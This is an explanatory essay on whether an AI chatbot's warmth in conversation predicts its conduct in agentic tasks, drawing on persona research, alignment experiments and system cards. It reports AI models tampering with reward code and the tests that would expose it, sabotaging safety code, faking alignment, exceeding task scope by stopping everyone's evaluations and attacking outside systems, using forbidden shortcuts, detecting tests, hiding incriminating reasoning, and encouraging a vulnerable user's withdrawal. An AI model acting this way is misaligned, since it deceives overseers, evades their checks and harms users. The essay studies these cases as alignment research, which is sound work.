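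Tice and colleagues (2026) intervened earlier, in the data that a model first learns from. When they increased the share of text describing well-behaved AI systems, the assistant they later trained from the model behaved better. More descriptions of badly behaved AI made it behave worse. Anthropic takes this as a reason to give models better role models than HAL 9000 and the Terminator. The result supports the view that good character can carry over from one kind of training to another. However, the texts described how an AI acts, and a friendly tone alone would give a model much less to learn from.

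### A mask or a simulator

Even a thoroughly kind Assistant persona would be poor evidence of a model's intent if something else controlled the model's behavior. Some people picture a language model as a shoggoth, an alien creature wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the model has its own aims and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. Anthropic compares such a model to an actor playing Hamlet who makes the prince call for higher pay for actors, which the audience could not have predicted by studying Hamlet's character.

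Anthropic contrasts this with a view of the model as a neutral simulator, like a computer's operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own. On this view, all the goals belong to the Assistant, so a developer who gave it good character would have little else to worry about.

An intermediate possibility is directly relevant to training for approval. If a developer trains a chatbot to keep users engaged, the model might learn a simple mechanism, which Anthropic calls a router, that switches between characters until one holds the user's attention. None of the characters would need to want to keep the user engaged. A lonely user might end up talking to a sincerely caring character and correctly judge it to be kind, without knowing that the router selected it because it kept them talking. By the functional definition, intent belongs to the model's behavior as a whole, including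 the switching, so the model would serve engagement even if every character it enacted meant well.

A router could also mislead people without any character telling a lie. In another of Anthropic's examples, a developer trains a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to enact a character who knows and pretends not to. Or, whenever the subject comes up, it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. That character would be honest, but the user would still get a false impression of what the model knows.

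Anthropic gives two reasons to expect the Assistant's character to explain most of a chatbot's behavior. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has, leaving little room for new aims to develop. Second, the model has already learned to simulate people with goals, so adapting one of these simulated people is an easy way to fit the training data, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones to many uses instead of starting afresh.

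The experiments are less conclusive. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only a request for a poem about cats, without the chat format, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file. A model with strong aims of its own might have shown some sign of them, but it behaved much like a plain text predictor.

Another experiment counts against the purest version of the simulator view. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. The model would have to solve a probability problem if the coin landed heads, or write a program to poison a city's water if it landed tails. The model was continuing the user's message, not speaking as the Assistant, so a neutral predictor should have made the two outcomes about equally likely. Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it consistently favored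 the outcome that led to its preferred task. Before post-training, the same model usually stayed close to even odds.

Anthropic says the shoggoth view could explain this if the underlying model has acquired the Assistant's preferences, and the simulator view could if the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters. Either way, the preferences that appeared outside the Assistant's lines matched the Assistant's, which is mildly reassuring. But a choice between a math problem and mass poisoning is easy, and it doesn't show how the model would treat a user whose interests conflicted with its developer's.

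The researchers at Anthropic are confident that the persona selection model describes an important part of how current assistants behave. They are unsure how much it leaves out and whether it will stay accurate as companies put more effort into post-training. They did not notice it becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they call this an intuitive impression.

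Some readers of Anthropic's post were more doubtful. One suggested that GPT-4o's unhealthy interactions with some users may have no precedent in human writing, and that the model probably learned them from training for engagement. Another expected prolonged reinforcement learning to change the Assistant itself until it no longer resembled any human character. People could then no longer use their knowledge of warm human characters to predict what a warm Assistant would do, even though there would be no hidden actor behind it.

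## Does warmth in conversation predict conduct elsewhere?

Many people first use a chatbot for conversation and later let it do tasks for them, such as answering email, editing files or buying tickets. In these agentic tasks, the model takes a series of actions through software tools, often with nobody reading each step. Someone who found the chatbot kind in conversation may expect it to be equally careful with their files.

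If training on ratings has changed only how the model talks, its warmth in chat should not predict its conduct in tasks unlike the rated ones. If its warmth is part of a character that shapes everything it does, warmer models should behave at least somewhat better in those tasks. They could also behave worse, since the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warmer made more factual errors.

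Few experiments measure warmth and agentic conduct in the same models. Most measure something close to warmth, such as agreement with the user, safe replies in chat or a model's description of itself.

### From flattery to tampering

An early experiment tested whether a model that learns to please people goes on to do worse things. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks in which it could earn reward without doing what its developers wanted. At first it could do this by flattering users or agreeing with their politics, and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward.

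After the full series, the model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of those trials it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials, so its true rate was very probably below 0.003%. Retraining the first model not to exploit the early tasks made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

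This experiment doesn't test warmth, and it only partly tests approval-seeking, because before the final task the model had also practiced falsifying a checklist, which is much closer to tampering than flattery is. The tampering rate was also tiny, at 0.14%, though that would still be about 1,400 cases in a million tasks.

Later experiments found larger effects. In a study by Williams and colleagues, one model that had learned to encourage risky choices also lied about bookings, although its own training had not included bookings. The most relevant later study came from Anthropic and used some of the company's real training tasks.

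### Safety training that worked only in chat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious people and pretending to share its developers' goals. When the researchers had it work on the code for a safety project, it attempted sabotage in 12% of runs.

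The researchers then gave the model RLHF safety training with ordinary chat-style prompts. Afterward it behaved well on chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

This is a clear example of a link that holds only in the situations that raters scored. MacDiarmid and colleagues measured good conduct in chat, not warmth, but their result also weakens the case for relying on warmth. A model's refusal of harmful requests is more direct evidence of its intent than a friendly tone is. If good conduct in chat did not reveal the problem, a friendly tone probably wouldn't have either.

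This result partly supports both sides of the argument. Cheating on code spread to other kinds of misconduct, as the character view predicts, but the good behavior the model learned in chat did not spread to agentic work. The persona selection model can explain the difference. A character who behaves well everywhere and one who behaves well only in conversation would write the same chat replies, so training on those replies can't favor the first over the second.

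Preventing the model from cheating also prevented the wider misconduct. Safety training on a greater variety of situations helped too. Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, reduced the wider misconduct by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated on nearly every task.

The success of more varied safety training suggests that conduct in chat is better evidence of conduct elsewhere when developers also train models to behave well in the work users delegate. But the two could still differ in any situation the training leaves out.

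MacDiarmid and colleagues chose tasks they knew a model could exploit and told the model how to do it. Their result shows that a model can behave well in chat and badly elsewhere after fairly realistic training, but not how often this happens in models that companies release.

### Models' descriptions of themselves

A chatbot may also describe itself as caring or honest, and users may take that as a sign of how it will behave. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether such descriptions predict a model's choices. They gave 12 models standard questionnaires about self-regulation and the Big Five personality traits, which include agreeableness, the trait closest to warmth. The models ranged from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

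The models then completed tasks adapted from psychology. They played a card game that rewarded some risk-taking, sorted words in a test of social bias and rated their confidence in factual answers. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the models for a judgment on a moral dilemma, then asked again, adding that the user held the opposite view.

About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so the descriptions had some connection to behavior. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction that research on people would predict, close to the 50% expected by chance. Expecting an agreeable model to act like an agreeable person would therefore have been little better than guessing.

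Larger models came closer to the human pattern. Across all the links, the direction matched the human one in 64% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, though only the Qwen figure was clearly better than chance. Self-descriptions may therefore become more informative as models improve. All of these models are much weaker than the leading assistants of 2026, so the average result may not apply to current chatbots.

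Han and colleagues also instructed models to adopt an agreeable persona, then used regression to test which measurements predicted whether a model had received this instruction. The model's agreeableness score predicted it strongly (coefficient 3.95), while its sycophancy barely did (0.03, not statistically significant). Across different wordings of the persona, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, so some wordings may have had a small effect.

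Agreeable people tend to give in to others. If the persona had changed the models' conduct as well as their self-descriptions, it would probably have made them more sycophantic, so in this case it was safer that only the self-descriptions changed.

The study measures how models describe themselves, not how warmly they reply, and it produced the personas with prompts rather than training. Maiya and colleagues found that trained characters were harder to dislodge than prompted ones, so a trained character might affect conduct even when a prompted one does not.

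### Drift in emotional conversations

Models can drift away from the Assistant persona even within conversation. *The Assistant Axis* measured this drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers recorded each model's activations while it played 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and pirate. They defined the axis as the difference between the default Assistant's activations and the average for the roles.

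Next, other language models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each type of topic. The three models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about whether AI is conscious. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis.

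To test whether this drift affects conduct, the researchers had a model answer a harmless question in a role and then asked it a harmful one. The further its first reply was from the Assistant, the more likely its second was to be harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance from the Assistant accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

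In one of the study's example conversations, a simulated user described a traumatic experience and began to withdraw from other people. As Qwen drifted from the Assistant persona, it promised "I will be with you forever" and encouraged the withdrawal. It also missed a possible reference to suicide. The model was failing to serve the user's interests, though many people would read its promise as a sign of good intent. The researchers did not score warmth, and a single simulated conversation can't show how often warm replies fail users in this way.

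They then tried to prevent the drift with a method called activation capping:

$$h' = h - v\,\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

Here $h$ is the model's original activations at one layer and $v$ is the Assistant direction, scaled to length 1. The term $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far the activations point toward the Assistant. The formula raises this value to $\tau$ if it is lower and otherwise changes nothing. Capping several layers at once cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful role, without reducing the models' overall scores on tests of their abilities, including one of emotional intelligence.

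When the researchers replayed the conversation about trauma with capping, Qwen still comforted the user but also encouraged them to seek out other people. It could therefore comfort the user without the harmful conduct.

Two other results support the view that warmth is part of a wider character. When the researchers moved versions of Gemma and Llama that had not been post-trained toward the Assistant end of the axis, the models more often completed descriptions of a speaker with words such as "friendly", "kind" and "helpful". In Qwen, one of the main directions separating the roles had caregivers, counselors and healers at one end and hackers, spies and saboteurs at the other. If a model represents care and harmlessness together, training one might strengthen the other.

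However, the corresponding direction arranged the roles roughly from passionate to robotic in Llama, and from solitary to sociable in Gemma. The default Assistant was also not at the caring extreme in Qwen. The study examined how models represent characters and reply in chat, and did not include agentic tasks.

### Evidence from system cards

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and their results. System cards can cover both a model's manner in conversation and its conduct in agentic work. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists an increase in warmth, along with far fewer unwanted high-stakes actions than in Claude Opus 4.6 and less than half as much deception-related behavior. Some serious lapses remained, including a case in which a user asked the model to stop one evaluation and it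 stopped everyone's evaluations.

Other comparisons measure traits that are only related to warmth. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 showed less sycophancy and less self-initiated risky behavior than Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users try to draw the model into unhealthy emotional reliance over a long conversation. Astra followed OpenAI's policies in these conversations more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and caused fewer unwanted outcomes in agentic work.

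In all three comparisons, conduct improved both in conversation and in agentic tasks, as the character view predicts. But each compares a new model with an older model from the same company, and developers try to improve both kinds of conduct. OpenAI trained Astra to respond well to signs of mental health problems and, separately, to use common sense in agentic settings. Its conduct could have improved in both areas without either causing the other. Also, only the Mythos Preview comparison includes warmth itself.

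OpenAI's figures also allow a rough comparison of four models. HealthBench tests the quality and safety of answers about health, and its Professional version covers questions from clinicians. In the workplace tests, models use software such as email and sales tools. A misaligned outcome here is an unintended result, like an unauthorized payment or a leak of private data.

| Results from OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
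|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Consensus score | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional score | 55.7 | 57.7 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| Misaligned outcomes at work | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Misaligned outcomes with rules on when to ask for approval | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Sol and Astra had the same score on HealthBench Consensus, yet without the approval rules Sol caused misaligned outcomes more than five times as often. The Professional scores match conduct at work somewhat better, but Sol scored higher than Terra and still behaved worse. Four models from one company are too few to establish a pattern, and HealthBench measures the quality of advice rather than warmth. Instructions also matter, since giving Sol rules about when to ask for approval cut its rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% (last row).

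Good conduct in one agentic task may not predict good conduct even in a similar one. OpenAI gave models extremely hard cybersecurity problems and planted a forbidden shortcut. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol made a substantial attempt to use the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never tried. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on other hard cybersecurity problems, with a simulated internet connection that seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked systems outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A friendly tone in chat has much less in common with either test than the tests have with each other.

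It is also hard to create test situations that a model would treat as unobserved. In simulated coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found such signs in 41% to 51% of Astra's runs, depending on the reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it observed were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

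Reading a model's reasoning may become a less reliable check too. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

### A study that could compare models

These results do not allow a useful comparison of warmth and agentic conduct across models. Pulipaka and colleagues scored eight leading models on sycophancy and on how they handle users' feelings, but did not test them on agentic work. OpenAI's workplace results cover four models, all its own, so at most four models could appear in both sets.

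A better study would test several dozen models from many developers, including some with a plain manner. People who did not know which model they were reading would rate how well-meaning its replies seemed. The models would then do agentic work in which the user's interests conflicted with an easier or more profitable course and nothing suggested that anyone would check. For example, a model might fill in an insurance application for a user when the operator earned a commission on the worse policy. The researchers would score what happened to the user without reading the model's account of its work, because a friendly account might make them lenient.

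In testing whether warmth predicts conduct, the number of models matters more than the number of conversations. With 12 models, as in the study by Han and colleagues, the correlation between warmth and conduct would have to be about 0.58 to reach statistical significance. With 30 models it would have to be about 0.36, and with 100 about 0.20. Models from the same developer tend to resemble each other, so the correlation would actually have to be higher than these figures.

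Current assistants may also be too similar in warmth to reveal a link. Suppose the correlation is $r$ across models with a wide range of manners, and let $u$ be the spread of warmth among the models in the study divided by the spread in that wider group. If the link is linear and equally noisy throughout, the correlation in the study will be

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If $r$ is 0.5 and current assistants vary only a third as much in warmth, $r'$ is about 0.19. A study of 30 commercial chatbots would probably miss a correlation that small. Adding plainer models to the sample would make the link easier to detect.

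Capability could also create a misleading correlation between warmth and good conduct. More capable models may be better both at sounding considerate and at avoiding accidents, so the researchers would need to compare models of similar ability. Otherwise, warmth might predict conduct only because it reflects capability, which users could judge by looking up a benchmark score.

Even a strong correlation would not show that training for warmth changes conduct. To test whether it does, researchers could make copies of a model that has only learned to predict text. They could train the copies on warm, plain and cold versions of the same replies, and train another on warm replies that also correct users' mistakes. All the copies would then do the same agentic tasks.

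If warmth is only a style of talking, the warm, plain and cold copies should behave about equally well. Detecting a drop in the misconduct rate from 20% to 15% would take about 900 runs per copy. The researchers would also have to repeat each kind of training several times, because two copies trained on the same replies can behave differently by chance.
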